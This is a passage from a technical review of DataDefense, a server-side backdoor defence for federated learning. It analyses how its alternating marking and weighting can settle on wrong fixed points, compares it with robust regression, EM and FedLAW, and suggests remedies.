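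In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) measured how much knowledge of the trigger can help a defence. Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained models to recognise hostile network traffic. The attacker added a fixed amount to certain features of its traffic so that the model would classify it as harmless. The defence, RepGuard, compares each client's model with one that the server trains on trusted data. With RepGuard alone, the attack succeeded 49% of the time. The researchers then added a check in which the server applied the attacker's exact trigger to trusted examples and penalised clients whose models then classified those examples differently. Attack success fell to 12%, while classification quality hardly changed.

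DataDefense uses less information than this check, because its attack examples aren't marked and the detector has to find them. But those examples contain the trigger, and the nine other methods in the main comparison didn't have them. That comparison therefore can't show how much of DataDefense's advantage comes from its algorithm and how much from its data.

Two more tests would help separate these effects. In the first, the server would compute client weights from the true markings, which would show how much the detector's mistakes weaken the defence. In the second, a rival method would get the same defence set. For instance, the server could run Krum after removing every client whose model gives the attacker's label to most of the examples marked as poisoned.

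FLTrust is also missing from the results, although Purohit and colleagues present it in their conference slides as the earlier defence that uses server data. They note that FLTrust isn't designed for edge-case attacks, but neither is Krum, which they did test. FLTrust could have used the same 100 trusted examples.

FLTrust might still have done worse than the joint method. In tests by Tusar and Sazid, a strong trigger succeeded 93% of the time against FLTrust on one dataset, compared with 95% without a defence. On another, FLTrust reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to 59%. Both results are much worse than the 2% success rate that Cao and colleagues reported for a backdoor on CIFAR-10, so it is hard to predict how FLTrust would have ranked in the comparison.

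### Choosing β without seeing the attack

The defender's choice of β mattered more than most other settings. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 patch task, where 100 of the 500 defence examples were poisoned:

| β | Examples marked | Unavoidable errors | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | at least 50 poisoned examples missed | 5.10% |
| 0.2 | 100 | none | 2.04% |
| 0.3 | 150 | at least 50 clean examples marked | 11.22% |
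| 0.5 | 250 | at least 150 clean examples marked | 12.24% |

DataDefense's accuracy stayed within 0.1 points as β changed, but attack success varied sixfold, although Purohit and colleagues describe the method as invariant to β. With β at 0.3 or 0.5, DataDefense did about as well as SparseFed, which had an attack success rate of 11.67% without using a defence set. In this test, setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high.

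The recommended way to choose β is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest attack success. Researchers can do this because they created the attack. A real defender would need known examples of the attack to measure its success, and could simply mark those examples in the defence set instead.

A defender could instead estimate β from the hand check of 50 random examples described earlier. If the true share is 20%, the estimate would fall between 10% and 30% about nine times out of ten. The server could also measure attack success on the ten or so poisoned examples found this way, but ten are too few to tell a 2% success rate from an 11% one.

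A fair comparison also requires equal tuning. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They recommend using default settings for every defence or tuning each with the same effort. Most defences they examined had settings chosen by experiment, with no clear way to choose them for an unknown attack. They also call reliance on poisoned data a significant assumption, because a defender would need examples of every possible attack.

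### Independent tests of the rivals

Two benchmarks from 2025 each cover 17 defences for federated learning, but neither includes DataDefense. One, a separate *SoK* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes both FLTrust and edge-case attacks, so it could supply the missing comparison. The other, *BackFed* by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), retests several of the defences that DataDefense beat.

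The retests show that a ranking can depend heavily on the attack. The table gives attack success for patch backdoors on CIFAR-10. In the second column, attackers controlled 10% of clients and poisoned those clients' training whenever the server picked them. In the third, all the attackers took part in just one round and scaled up their updates.

| Rule | Purohit and colleagues | Dao and colleagues, repeated attack | Dao and colleagues, one-round attack |
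|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.5% | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 100% | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Median | 31.0% | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.4% | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 97.5% | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Limit on update length | 97.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Krum is the worst rule in the first column and the best in the second. Dao and colleagues explain that scaled updates from several attackers lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum chooses one of the attackers' updates. A limit on update length stopped the one-round attack completely, but it did nothing against the attacker in the DataDefense tests, who had prepared for such a limit. The patches, networks and client data also differed between the two studies. Beating these rules under one attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence would beat them under another.

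Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. The developers of one attack trained and tested it on the same data, and the success of another fell sharply after the benchmark's developers fixed a bug. Such mistakes can make a defence or an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Measuring the whole run

Purohit and colleagues report most of their results as a single number measured at the end of training. When 15% of the trusted examples had errors, attack success was high at first, then fell below 20% for Southwest planes and below 5% for patches. It also rose a lot at first when attackers came from a fixed pool. Anyone who used the global model in those early rounds would have been exposed to the backdoor.

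Dao and colleagues report the average attack success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest value in any round, and the number of rounds above 50% after the attackers stop. One rule they tested reverses the update for parameters on which too few clients agree. With this rule, the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 had an average success of 2.8%, but its success peaked at 100% and was above 50% in 133 rounds after the attack ended. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a central server, also records peak values. It reports the highest attack success on any honest client, both during training and at the end.

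Results can also vary between runs with the same settings. Abad and colleagues ran several defences ten times each, and attack success varied widely for more than half of them. Tusar and Sazid found a large, statistically significant advantage for their method on one dataset with three random seeds, but the advantage disappeared when they used six. The DataDefense tables don't show the spread between runs, so some of the smaller differences might change in a second run.

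### Tests that are still missing

The DataDefense tests are in some respects better than usual for this field. Of the 50 papers on federated defences that Khan and colleagues surveyed, about 30% used only MNIST, where even weak defences can look strong, and about 40% used simple attacks. Purohit and colleagues tested DataDefense on pictures, digits and text, using a strong attack and, in one comparison, clients whose data differed.

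They did not report a test without an attack, though Abad and colleagues recommend one for every defence. Even with a clean defence set, a β of 0.2 would make the server penalise clients for classifying 100 clean examples correctly. The loss of accuracy could be large. When Abad and colleagues ran Meta-Sift with default settings on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, the resulting model was only 12.6% accurate.

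The results also don't show what happens to honest rare data. The defended model did not label the other 84.70% of Southwest images "truck", but it may have given some of them another wrong label, such as "frog". A tester could check this by measuring how often the model labels the Southwest images "airplane", which is correct. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each class and each client, since an overall average can hide poor results for a few. Only 4% of the papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients.

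*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) presents a benchmark for a related setting, in which each client holds different features of the same records. It examines how much a defence depends on assumptions such as clean validation data, trusted examples, prior knowledge of the attack and defence-specific tuning. DataDefense relies on trusted examples, prior knowledge of the attack and β. To test its reliance on prior knowledge, a tester could replace a growing share of the attack examples with pictures of another airline's planes or with patches of another colour, and record when the defence stops working.

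Attackers who know how a defence works can adapt to it. About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested against such an attacker. The attacker in the DataDefense tests had adapted to limits on update length, but not to a server that scores clients on a defence set.

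## When alternating optimisation settles on the wrong answer

DataDefense uses its current marking to evaluate the clients' models and its current global model to correct the marking. If the marking and the model are wrong in matching ways, each step leaves the other's error in place, and the optimisation stays at a wrong fixed point, a state that neither step changes.

### Two fixed points in a set of five

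Suppose a defence set has four clean examples and one Southwest plane labelled "truck". Both models give each clean example's label a probability of 0.9. For the plane, the honest clients' model gives "truck" a probability of 0.05, and the attacker's model gives it 0.95. The server must mark one example as poisoned. To keep the weight step simple, it gives all the weight to one of the two models.

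J, the objective behind both steps, adds up −log f for the unmarked examples and −log(1 − f) for the marked one, where f is the probability of the example's label. With the honest model and the plane marked,

J = 4 × 0.105 + 0.051 = 0.47

With the attacker's model and a clean example marked,

J = 3 × 0.105 + 2.303 + 0.051 = 2.67

These are the values for all four combinations:

| Global model | Plane marked | Clean example marked |
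|---|---|---|
| Honest clients' | 0.47 | 5.61 |
| Attacker's | 3.42 | 2.67 |

The detector step can only move along a row, and the weight step can only move within a column. From the bottom right, marking the plane instead would raise J to 3.42, and switching to the honest model would raise it to 5.61. The server could reach 0.47 only by changing the marking and the model at once, which alternating optimisation never does. Averaging the two models doesn't help either, because under the current marking J falls as "truck" becomes more probable for the plane, so the best average puts all the weight on the attacker's model.

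The other two cells aren't fixed points, and the outcome from either depends on which step comes first. With the honest model and a clean example marked, a detector step leads to the right answer and a weight step to the wrong one. With the attacker's model and the plane marked, the outcomes are reversed. DataDefense takes small steps instead of full ones, so the relative speed of the two updates matters more than their order. The run tends to follow the first marking if the weights adapt much faster than the detector, and the first global model if the detector adapts faster.

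### A starting model that already has the backdoor

The detector step marks the example whose label is least probable under the global model. In the set of five, it marks the plane as long as the model gives "truck" a probability below 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, the model has mostly learned the backdoor, but the detector step would still mark the plane, and the weight step would then switch to the honest model. The alternation settles on the wrong answer only if the model is more confident about the poisoned example than about the clean ones.

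A clean example that is hard to recognise makes the trap much larger. Replace one of the four with a half-hidden frog whose label has a probability of 0.3 under every model. Now the server goes wrong whenever the global model gives "truck" a probability above 0.3. J also changes:

- honest model, plane marked: 3 × 0.105 + 1.204 + 0.051 = 1.57
- attacker's model, frog marked: 3 × 0.105 + 0.357 + 0.051 = 0.72

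The wrong fixed point now has the lower J, so a server that searched every marking and every model would still choose it. In these cases, J at the wrong fixed point minus J at the right one equals the log-odds of the wrongly marked clean example. This difference is +2.20 for a probability of 0.9 and −0.85 for 0.3, and it changes sign at 0.5.

Real defence sets contain many examples below that line. The CIFAR-10 tests of DataDefense started from a model with 76.08% accuracy, which would misclassify about 96 of 400 clean examples. The actual number may have been lower, because these examples came from the training set. When a model misclassifies an example, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5. If such a model also had a strong backdoor, the 96 hard examples would fill nearly all of the 100 places in the marking.

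If the example is extended to the full defence set of 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples, each poisoned example that the server marks makes J 2.94 lower for the honest model than for the attacker's, and each one it misses makes J 2.94 higher. The weight step therefore chooses the honest model only if the server has marked more than half of the poisoned examples. Because hard clean examples take 96 places, the server has marked only four poisoned examples, and the weight step chooses the attacker's model.

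Purohit and colleagues warn that a poisoned starting model could lead to wrong markings and "derail the entire defense algorithm", so they fit the first detector to the trusted examples instead of to the global model's losses. This protects only the first marking, because the detector learns from the global model after that.

### How many trusted examples remove the trap

A server could have a rule against marking trusted examples as poisoned, although neither published listing of DataDefense includes one. Suppose three of the four clean examples in the original set of five are trusted. The attacker's model gives the fourth a log-odds of 2.20 and the plane 2.94, so the server marks the fourth. J is still 2.67, and the wrong fixed point remains. If all four are trusted, the server can mark only the plane. J is then 3.42 with the attacker's model and 0.47 with the honest one, so the weight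 step switches to the honest model and the wrong fixed point disappears.

Under the same rule, the server needs many trusted examples in the set of 500. In the worst case, the labels of all 400 clean examples are less probable than those of the poisoned ones. The server must then trust 351 clean examples, so that the other 49 leave room for 51 poisoned ones among the 100 it marks. In the more realistic case with 96 hard examples, the 100 trusted examples used in the tests would include about 24 of the hard ones if chosen at random. The other 72 would be marked, along with only 28 poisoned examples. The server would need about 200 randomly chosen trusted examples for more than half of the marked examples to be poisoned.

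The calculation shows why a handful of trusted examples can't rule out the wrong answer by themselves. It leaves out other ways they help, such as training the detector to recognise ordinary cars.

### A wrong poisoned fraction

The requirement to mark something is all that makes the wrong fixed point expensive in the set of five. Suppose β is zero, so that the server marks nothing. With the attacker's model,

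J = 4 × 0.105 + 0.051 = 0.47

This is exactly the value of J for the honest model, which does not predict the attacker's label, when the server has marked the plane as poisoned. The attacker's model has learned the label, and the server treats the plane as clean. If the attacker's model gave "truck" a slightly higher probability of 0.98, J would be 0.44, lower than for the honest model with the plane marked.

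A β that is above zero but too low can have a worse effect by making the right answer unstable. Suppose β is 0.08 for the same set of 500, and the defence starts in the best possible state, with the honest model and a perfect ranking. The server still marks only 40 of the poisoned examples and treats the other 60 as clean. The attacker's model fits those 60 much better, and its J is lower by 20 × 2.94 ≈ 59, so the weight step moves away from the honest model.

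In this example, the right answer becomes unstable once β falls below 0.1, half of the true share. DataDefense did not collapse at β = 0.1, where the attack success rate was only 5.10%. One possible reason is that the poison loss grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in the attacker's label. If the attacker's model gives that label a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the honest model has the lower J once the server has marked 31 of the 100 poisoned examples. Another possible reason is that the attacker was absent from most rounds.

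If β is too high, J penalises models that give a high probability to the correct labels of the clean examples in the extra places. This penalty is the same for both models in the constructed example, but in practice it would be largest for clients that have learned to recognise difficult pictures.

### When the attacker takes all the weight

DataDefense weights each client by its losses on the examples marked clean (a) and poisoned (b) and by its distance from the global model (d), rather than choosing a model directly. With coefficients (−1, 1, −0.1) and every example marked correctly, the two honest clients described earlier had all the weight.

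Reversing the marking swaps the two losses:

| Client | a | b | d | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1 | −2.7 | 0 |
| B (honest) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1 | −2.7 | 0 |
| C (attacker) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The attacker's score is barely above zero, but no other client has a positive score, so the attacker's model becomes the new global model. The detector then learns from this model to treat the poisoned labels as plausible. Gradient descent can't correct the coefficients in that round, because their gradient is zero when only one client has a positive score.

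A complete reversal is possible only if half of the defence set is poisoned. In the set of 500, the worst case is that all 100 examples marked as poisoned are clean. Each honest client then scores −0.75 and the attacker −0.05, so the weights are undefined, as they were for other poor markings.

The coefficients can also cause a failure even when the marking is perfect. The three clients have the same a and the same d, so the sign of the second coefficient alone determines which clients rank higher, and the attacker ranks first in half of all random starts. Gradient steps can correct this while several clients have positive scores. They cannot correct it in the one start in eight where all three coefficients are negative and the weights stay undefined. Anyone who reuses the code that Purohit and colleagues released should check whether it handles that case.

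### What happened when learning stopped

In one experiment, the defence failed quickly once its parameters stopped responding to the attack. Purohit and colleagues ran DataDefense for 100 rounds against a 14 × 14 pixel patch, the largest they tested, then stopped updating the detector and the coefficients while the federation continued to train. Attack success rose rapidly to 100%, and the attacker received more weight than the honest clients. When the updates continued throughout, the attack success rate for the same patch ended at 19.39%.

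They conclude that the server has to update both sets of parameters in every round. The experiment stopped updating both sets at the same time, so it shows that updating the pair matters but not whether each set needs updating. If the detector's printed step size is correct, the detector had practically stopped learning within a few rounds anyway, and the frozen coefficients would explain the whole difference. Running the test twice more, with only one set frozen each time, would show whether both need updating.

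When alternating optimisation settles on the wrong answer, a likely cause is that the backdoor has spread through the global model to the honest clients. They start each round from the global model, so once it has learned the patch, their own models will have partly learned it too. Suppose an honest client's loss on marked poison falls from 3.0 to 0.3, while the attacker's stays at 0.2. With coefficients (−1, 1, −0.1), the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.8 to 0.1. Small differences in accuracy or distance can then put the attacker ahead.

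The alternation was switched off in this experiment, so it doesn't show alternation reaching a wrong fixed point. But at a wrong fixed point, further updates change nothing, so the server is in much the same position as if they had stopped. The rise to 100% therefore gives an idea of how bad the result could be.

### What the convergence claim leaves out

Purohit and colleagues cite a proof that federated averaging converges and infer that their global model also converges for attacks where each client's weight has converged. But the convergence of the weights is what most needs a proof. The weights depend on the marking, which depends on the detector, which depends on the global model, so we cannot assume that the weights settle before the model does.

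Even if the client weights settle, they may settle on the wrong values. An attacker whose weight stays at 1 satisfies the condition, and the global model then converges to whatever the attacker sends. A useful guarantee would have to cover the two learning steps together and state which starting points lead to the right marking. Such guarantees exist for simpler problems, and their conditions show what DataDefense would need.

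### Regression with corrupted points

*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) traces alternating between data selection and model fitting to Legendre, who in 1805 proposed rejecting equations with inadmissibly large errors and determining the unknowns from the rest. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains the appeal of alternating. The true model would reveal the corrupted points, because they don't fit it, and ordinary least squares would recover the model from the uncorrupted points.

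The method that Bhatia and colleagues study, called TORRENT, fits a linear model to all the points, keeps the fraction 1 − β that lie closest to it, fits the model again to those, and repeats. Bhatia and colleagues prove that it recovers the true model exactly, when there is no other noise, under these conditions:

- The attacker changes only the outputs y and leaves the inputs x alone.
- β is at least the true corrupted share.
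- For inputs from a normal distribution, β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%.
- The number of points is large enough compared with the number of parameters.

The 1.5% limit is cautious, since variants of TORRENT worked with about 40% corruption in experiments. But no method can guarantee recovery once an attacker who has seen the data controls half of it, because the attacker can then make a different line fit as well as the true one. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) notes that the proofs for this kind of alternation need "sufficiently nice assumptions" about the inputs. A patch attack changes the inputs as well as the labels.

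TORRENT also has wrong fixed points when too much of the data is corrupted. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true slope is 0, so every uncorrupted point has y = 0. The attacker sets y = 1 for 80% of the points, and the method keeps the 20% closest to its current fit.

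As in the set of five, the answer depends on where the method starts. If it starts at slope 0, it keeps exactly the uncorrupted points and stays at 0. But a line through the origin with a slope of about 0.79 passes close to the corrupted points with x near 1.3. Of the 20% of points closest to this line, about 65% are corrupted, and fitting a new line to that 20% gives a slope of 0.79 again. The method therefore stays at this slope however many points it has. The usual start would avoid this wrong answer here, because fitting all the points gives a slope close to 0.

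Suggala and colleagues escape such traps by adapting the cut-off in each round and adding some randomness to it. They prove that this works even when nearly all the outputs are corrupted, provided that the inputs come from a normal distribution and the attacker chose the corruptions without seeing the data. The second condition fails when an attacker labels one airline's planes "truck", because the attacker has to see the images to choose which ones to mislabel.

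### Keeping the examples with the lowest loss

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use the same alternation for more general models. Each round of their method selects a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest loss, and retrains the model on them. For linear regression with corrupted outputs, they prove that the error at least halves in every round until it reaches a level set by the noise. The proof requires the share of clean examples to be above some threshold and the share kept to be smaller than the share of clean examples.

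Another of their theorems covers data that come from a mixture of several linear rules. The method converges to one of these rules if it starts close enough to that rule, compared with the others, and keeps a smaller share of the data than that rule accounts for. This applies to any of the rules, not just the true one. If half of the points follow y = x and half follow y = −x, a method that keeps 40% of the points can converge to either rule, depending on where it starts.

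If 20% of the data are poisoned and the method keeps 75%, the theorem can apply only to the clean rule. In linear regression, corrupted points then stand out because a single line cannot follow two rules and fits them poorly. A neural network, however, can classify ordinary pictures correctly and still label Southwest planes as trucks. The attacker's model in the set of five does this, so poor fit does not reveal the poisoned samples.

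The total loss of the kept examples, which Shen and Sanghavi call the trimmed loss, is even worse than J at separating the two models. Keeping four of the five examples gives 4 × 0.105 = 0.42 for the honest model. For the attacker's model, the kept examples are the plane and three clean examples, which give 3 × 0.105 + 0.051 = 0.37. Shen and Sanghavi prove that minimising the trimmed loss works for general models if the true model has the lowest trimmed loss by a clear margin. That condition fails here because the attacker's model has a lower trimmed loss than the honest one. J does better in this case because it also adds 2.30 to the attacker's model's total for the clean example that the server marked.

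Their experiments show that alternation can work well with neural networks when the starting point is good enough. On a small sample of handwritten digits with 40% of labels systematically wrong, training on all the data gave 66.7% accuracy. One round of selection raised this to 74.3% and five rounds to 85.0%, compared with 92.4% for a model trained only on the clean examples. Alternation can also recover from a poor first selection. In a test where the aim was to generate digits, 80% of the training pictures were digits and 20% were clothes. After the first round, the recovered share of clean pictures was 76.8%, slightly worse than before, but it then rose to 92.0%, 96.1%, 99.7% and 100%.

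In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker pasted a small mark on pictures from other classes and added them to a target class, where they made up about 5% of the pictures. With ordinary training, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. The method reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3% with four rounds of early-stopped training and one round of full training. Without early stopping, it performed poorly. The networks learned most clean pictures before the marked ones, so only an early model gave the marked ones a high loss. ABL, one of the detectors for centralised data, relies on the opposite order, with poisoned examples reaching a low loss first. Early stopping therefore helps only against attacks that the network learns slowly. Shen and Sanghavi also restarted the network from random parameters in each round to reduce the chance of getting stuck at a bad solution.

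The trimming theorem requires keeping less than the true clean share of examples, which is equivalent to setting β too high. That advice conflicts with the DataDefense results, where β = 0.3 led to more than twice the attack success of β = 0.1 when the true value was 0.2. The results probably differ because trimming only leaves a wrongly marked clean example out of training, while DataDefense penalises client models for classifying it correctly.

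### Mixtures and random starts

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to divide data into groups when nobody knows which point belongs where. It alternates between estimating each point's chance of belonging to each group and moving each group's centre to the average of the points, weighted by those chances. Every round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, just as alternating exact minimisation never raises J.

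*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows how little this guarantees. Suppose the data form three equally large groups, two fairly close together and the third very far away. EM can place one centre midway between the two close groups and the other two centres on the distant one. Even with unlimited data, no small adjustment improves this arrangement, because one of the two distant centres would have to cross the empty space to reach the close groups.

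Such failures can be the normal result of a random start. Jin and colleagues construct data in which groups lie in pairs, the pairs lie in pairs, and so on. A random start succeeds only if it puts the right number of centres in each part at every level. Their recursive upper bound on the chance of success is about 2% for 16 groups and 0.02% for 32, so trying many random starts soon becomes impractical. They conclude that EM needs a carefully chosen start.

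DataDefense distinguishes only two groups, clean and poisoned, and EM is more reliable with two. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work proving that EM finds the right answer for two well-separated groups from a reasonable starting point. But this result depends on knowing how widely each group is spread. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Gaussian Mixtures Are Transcendental* (2015) shows that if EM must also estimate the spreads, two groups can have any number of candidate solutions, and EM found seven with just 14 data points.

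Poisoned examples may also form several groups. Suppose one attacker mislabels planes and another mislabels cars, and the global model has learned only the plane backdoor. The detector can then find the mislabelled cars and fill the rest of its quota with hard clean examples, while the plane backdoor survives. This marking would look partly successful and could still be a fixed point. Purohit and colleagues leave defences against several simultaneous backdoors to future work.

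### Confirmation bias in self-training

The closest parallel in neural network training is self-training, in which a model labels unlabelled examples and then learns from those labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) show that the simple version overfits to its own mistakes, which they call confirmation bias. They reduce it by blending pairs of training examples (mixup) and including a minimum number of properly labelled examples in every training batch.

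In DataDefense, the marking corresponds to the model's own labels, and the trusted examples correspond to the properly labelled ones. The results of Arazo and colleagues are therefore a reason to use the trusted examples in every update of the detector, which only one of the two published listings does.

According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), confirmation bias is more severe with fewer labels, and its severity also depends on how accurate the model's labels are early in training. DataDefense recovered in its patch test even though its first marking was worse than chance, whereas on this account it should have done badly.

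It probably helped that the DataDefense server can only average the models that clients return, whereas a self-trained network can fit almost any set of wrong labels. In a round without an attacker, no choice of weights can add the backdoor to a clean global model. Nine out of ten rounds in the main tests had no attacker, so the detector had time to learn from a mostly clean model.

But the rarity of attackers can't be the whole explanation. When 40 of the 200 clients were attackers and the server picked ten clients at random, about 90% of rounds included at least one attacker. The server still recovered from its early errors, which it could not have done with the full steps in the set of five. That test also started from a pre-trained model that presumably had no backdoor, and no published test started from a model with one.

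## Preventing and spotting that failure

The first precaution against a wrong fixed point is to start from a model without a backdoor. Other precautions change how the server marks examples or when it stops adjusting the client weights. A method called FedLAW changes the alternation itself.

### Starting from a clean model

The server's owner can start from a model trained before any clients joined, or trained elsewhere on data the attacker couldn't reach. In the example with two fixed points, the server reaches the right answer if it starts with the honest model and updates the detector first.

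The clean model also has to be fairly accurate. With the defence set of 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples, the weight step chose the honest model only if the server had marked more than half of the poisoned ones. A clean model with 76% accuracy gives improbable labels to about 96 clean examples and the 100 poisoned ones. If it ranks these 196 in random order, the 100 that the server marks include about 51 poisoned ones, which is barely enough. With 90% accuracy, they include about 71. A model with random parameters has no backdoor either, but the server would mark only about 20 poisoned examples using it.

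This precaution has little downside in a new federation. If the federation has run for months, going back to an old model discards the training done since then, and the owner has to know roughly when the attack began.

### Fixing the trusted examples as clean

The server should also never mark a trusted example as poisoned. Both listings of DataDefense lack this rule, but an implementer can add it by ranking only the other examples.

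The drawback of fixing trusted examples as clean is that mistakes become permanent. If 15 of the 100 poisoned examples are trusted by mistake, the server will never mark them as poisoned and will mark 15 clean examples instead. DataDefense tolerated a 15% error rate among its trusted examples, but that result may not hold when their labels are fixed.

As calculated earlier, 100 trusted examples are too few to rule out the wrong answer in this defence set. Some of them may be more useful as a test. The owner can keep 20 out of the detector's training and check whether the detector ranks any of them among the 100 most suspicious examples. If the detector marks the right examples, none of the 20 will be among them. At the wrong fixed point, it marked 96 of the 400 clean examples, so the chance that none of the 20 would be marked is only about 0.4%.

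### Trying several starting markings

Running the whole federation several times would be a lot of work for the clients. The server can instead reuse the models that clients returned in a single round. It holds these models fixed, alternates between updating the marking and the weights from 20 different starting markings, and compares the final values of J. At ten steps per start, this takes about 100,000 evaluations, compared with 5,000 for the client measurements in an ordinary round.

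Comparing J finds the right answer in the original set of five, but not in the version with the half-hidden frog, where the wrong answer has the lower J.

Checking the examples on which the runs disagree is safer. In the case with the frog, the two answers differ only in whether the server marks the frog or the plane, and a person can tell which is right by looking at both pictures. In the set of 500, the two markings differ on 192 examples, made up of 96 poisoned ones that only the right marking includes and 96 clean ones that only the wrong marking includes, so checking a few from each group is enough. A person can't tell which marking is right if the poisoned examples have correct labels and an invisible trigger. No starting marking helps if every returned model has learned the backdoor.

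### Training the detector first, then freezing the weights

The detector still learns from the global model in all of these remedies. The owner can remove that dependence by training the detector before federated learning begins, with a method for centralised data such as SCR or ASSET. The server then learns the client weights from a fixed marking and keeps them constant for the rest of training, much as Yu and Fang's method sets its weights before it trains the global model. A backdoor in the global model can't corrupt this marking, but the server also can't correct the detector's mistakes later.

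The main evidence against freezing is an experiment by Purohit and colleagues in which the attack took over after they stopped all updates. However, they froze the three coefficients used to compute the client weights, so the weights still changed with each round's measurements. If they had frozen the weights themselves, a client with zero weight would have stayed excluded.

Freezing the weights is possible only when the same clients take part throughout, as hospitals or banks might. It also gives an attacker a reason to behave well until the weights are fixed.

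### Choosing weights by the step they cause

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, by Javad Parsa and colleagues, presents FedLAW, which learns one weight per client together with the global model. It is meant for a moderate number of long-lived clients and uses no defence set. The aim is to minimise

Σᵢ cᵢLᵢ(w)

where cᵢ is the weight of client i and Lᵢ(w) is the average loss of the global model w on that client's data.

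FedLAW evaluates a set of client weights by the loss the model would have after the update those weights produce. Plain alternation instead updates the model with the current weights, holds it fixed, and then gives the most weight to the clients with the lowest losses. It is slow to exclude a client that reports normal losses but sends reversed gradients.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 0, and the losses of clients A, B and C are ½(w − 2.2)², ½(w − 1.8)² and ½(w − 2.0)². The true gradients are −2.2, −1.8 and −2.0, but C is an attacker and sends +2.0. With equal weights and a step size of 0.3, the server gets a trial model of 0.20. It now has to choose two clients and weight them equally:

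| Clients kept | Average loss at the trial model | Model after these clients' own step | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.64 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 1.81 | 0.03 | 2.15 |
| B and C | 1.45 | −0.03 | 1.87 |

Plain alternation uses the second column and keeps B and C, because C's loss is lower than A's. Using the last column would keep A and B instead, because their gradients agree and move the model towards 2, while C's gradient cancels that of either honest client.

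### Deriving the update

With 200 clients the server can't test every group, so FedLAW takes a gradient step on the function

Φ(c) = Σᵢ cᵢLᵢ(w − η Σⱼ cⱼgⱼ)

where gⱼ is the gradient that client j sends and η is the model's step size. Each weight cₖ affects Φ in two ways, by multiplying client k's loss and by moving the model at which the server measures all the losses. The derivative therefore has two terms:

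∂Φ/∂cₖ = Lₖ(w̃) − η · gₖ · ĝ

Here w̃ is the trial model, and ĝ is the weighted average of the gradients clients send for w̃. The product gₖ · ĝ is positive when client k's gradient points the same way as the average. Plain alternation has only the loss term.

The server moves the weights against this derivative with a second step size, κ:

hₖ = cₖ − κLₖ(w̃) + κη · gₖ · ĝ

In the example, the clients send −2.0, −1.6 and +1.8 for the trial model, so ĝ is −0.6.

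| Client | Loss at the trial model | Agreement gₖ · ĝ | 0.3 × agreement − loss | hₖ with κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.32 | −1.60 | 0.173 |
| B | 1.28 | 1.08 | −0.96 | 0.238 |
| C | 1.62 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.135 |

The agreement term moves C from second place to last.

The server turns these numbers into weights by keeping the s largest and setting the others to zero. It then adds the same amount to each number it kept so that they sum to one, while keeping every weight between zero and a cap t. With s = 2, it adds 0.295 to both A's and B's numbers, which gives weights of 0.47 and 0.53. A cap of 0.5 would make the two weights equal.

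The limit s forces the server to exclude clients, and the cap t on each client's weight stops it from relying on a few. The product of s and t must be at least 1 for the weights to sum to 1. In the tests with 200 clients and 80 attackers, s was 120 and t was 1/110, so at least 110 clients had to share the weight.

In those tests, s always equals the true number of honest clients, which a real defender doesn't know. Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s equal to the total number of clients and lowering it gradually, or choosing it by validation. But accuracy on ordinary validation data won't show whether a value of s lets a backdoor through.

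### What the second exchange costs

The server has to contact the clients twice in each round that updates the weights, once to get gradients for the current model and once to get losses and gradients for the trial model. Like other checks on individual clients, the method rules out secure aggregation. In the main tests, Parsa and colleagues updated the weights only in the first 20 rounds, which added 20 exchanges to the 200 for handwritten digits or the 400 for CIFAR-10.

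Twenty rounds may be too few against a careful attacker. In another test, 80 of 200 clients sent reversed gradients with a little noise. Their mean weight reached almost zero around round 22 when they reported the honest clients' average loss, and around round 28 when they reported a loss one standard deviation lower. A server that froze the weights at round 20 would have left these attackers with some influence. Waiting until the weights stop changing is safer than fixing the number of rounds in advance.

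Implementers should also check which loss the clients report. The formula needs the loss of the trial model, but in the published pseudocode each client reports the loss of its own model after local training. A client with flipped labels can learn those labels during local training, which would make its loss look more normal.

### FedLAW compared with plain alternation

Parsa and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with ten clients, four of them malicious. The mix of digits was very different on each client. The malicious clients flipped labels, reversed their gradients, or trained on images with a black square and random labels. In a fourth attack, two reversed their gradients and the other two later added noise to the model's parameters.

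FedLAW and plain alternation both eventually suppressed the attackers, but FedLAW did so sooner, especially when attackers reversed their gradients. FedLAW's accuracy matched or exceeded that of plain alternation under every attack. Because plain alternation also suppressed the attackers, the comparison shows that FedLAW is faster but not that it avoids wrong fixed points.

On CIFAR-10, the comparison was with other robust rules. The table shows accuracy with 200 moderately heterogeneous clients, 40% of them malicious:

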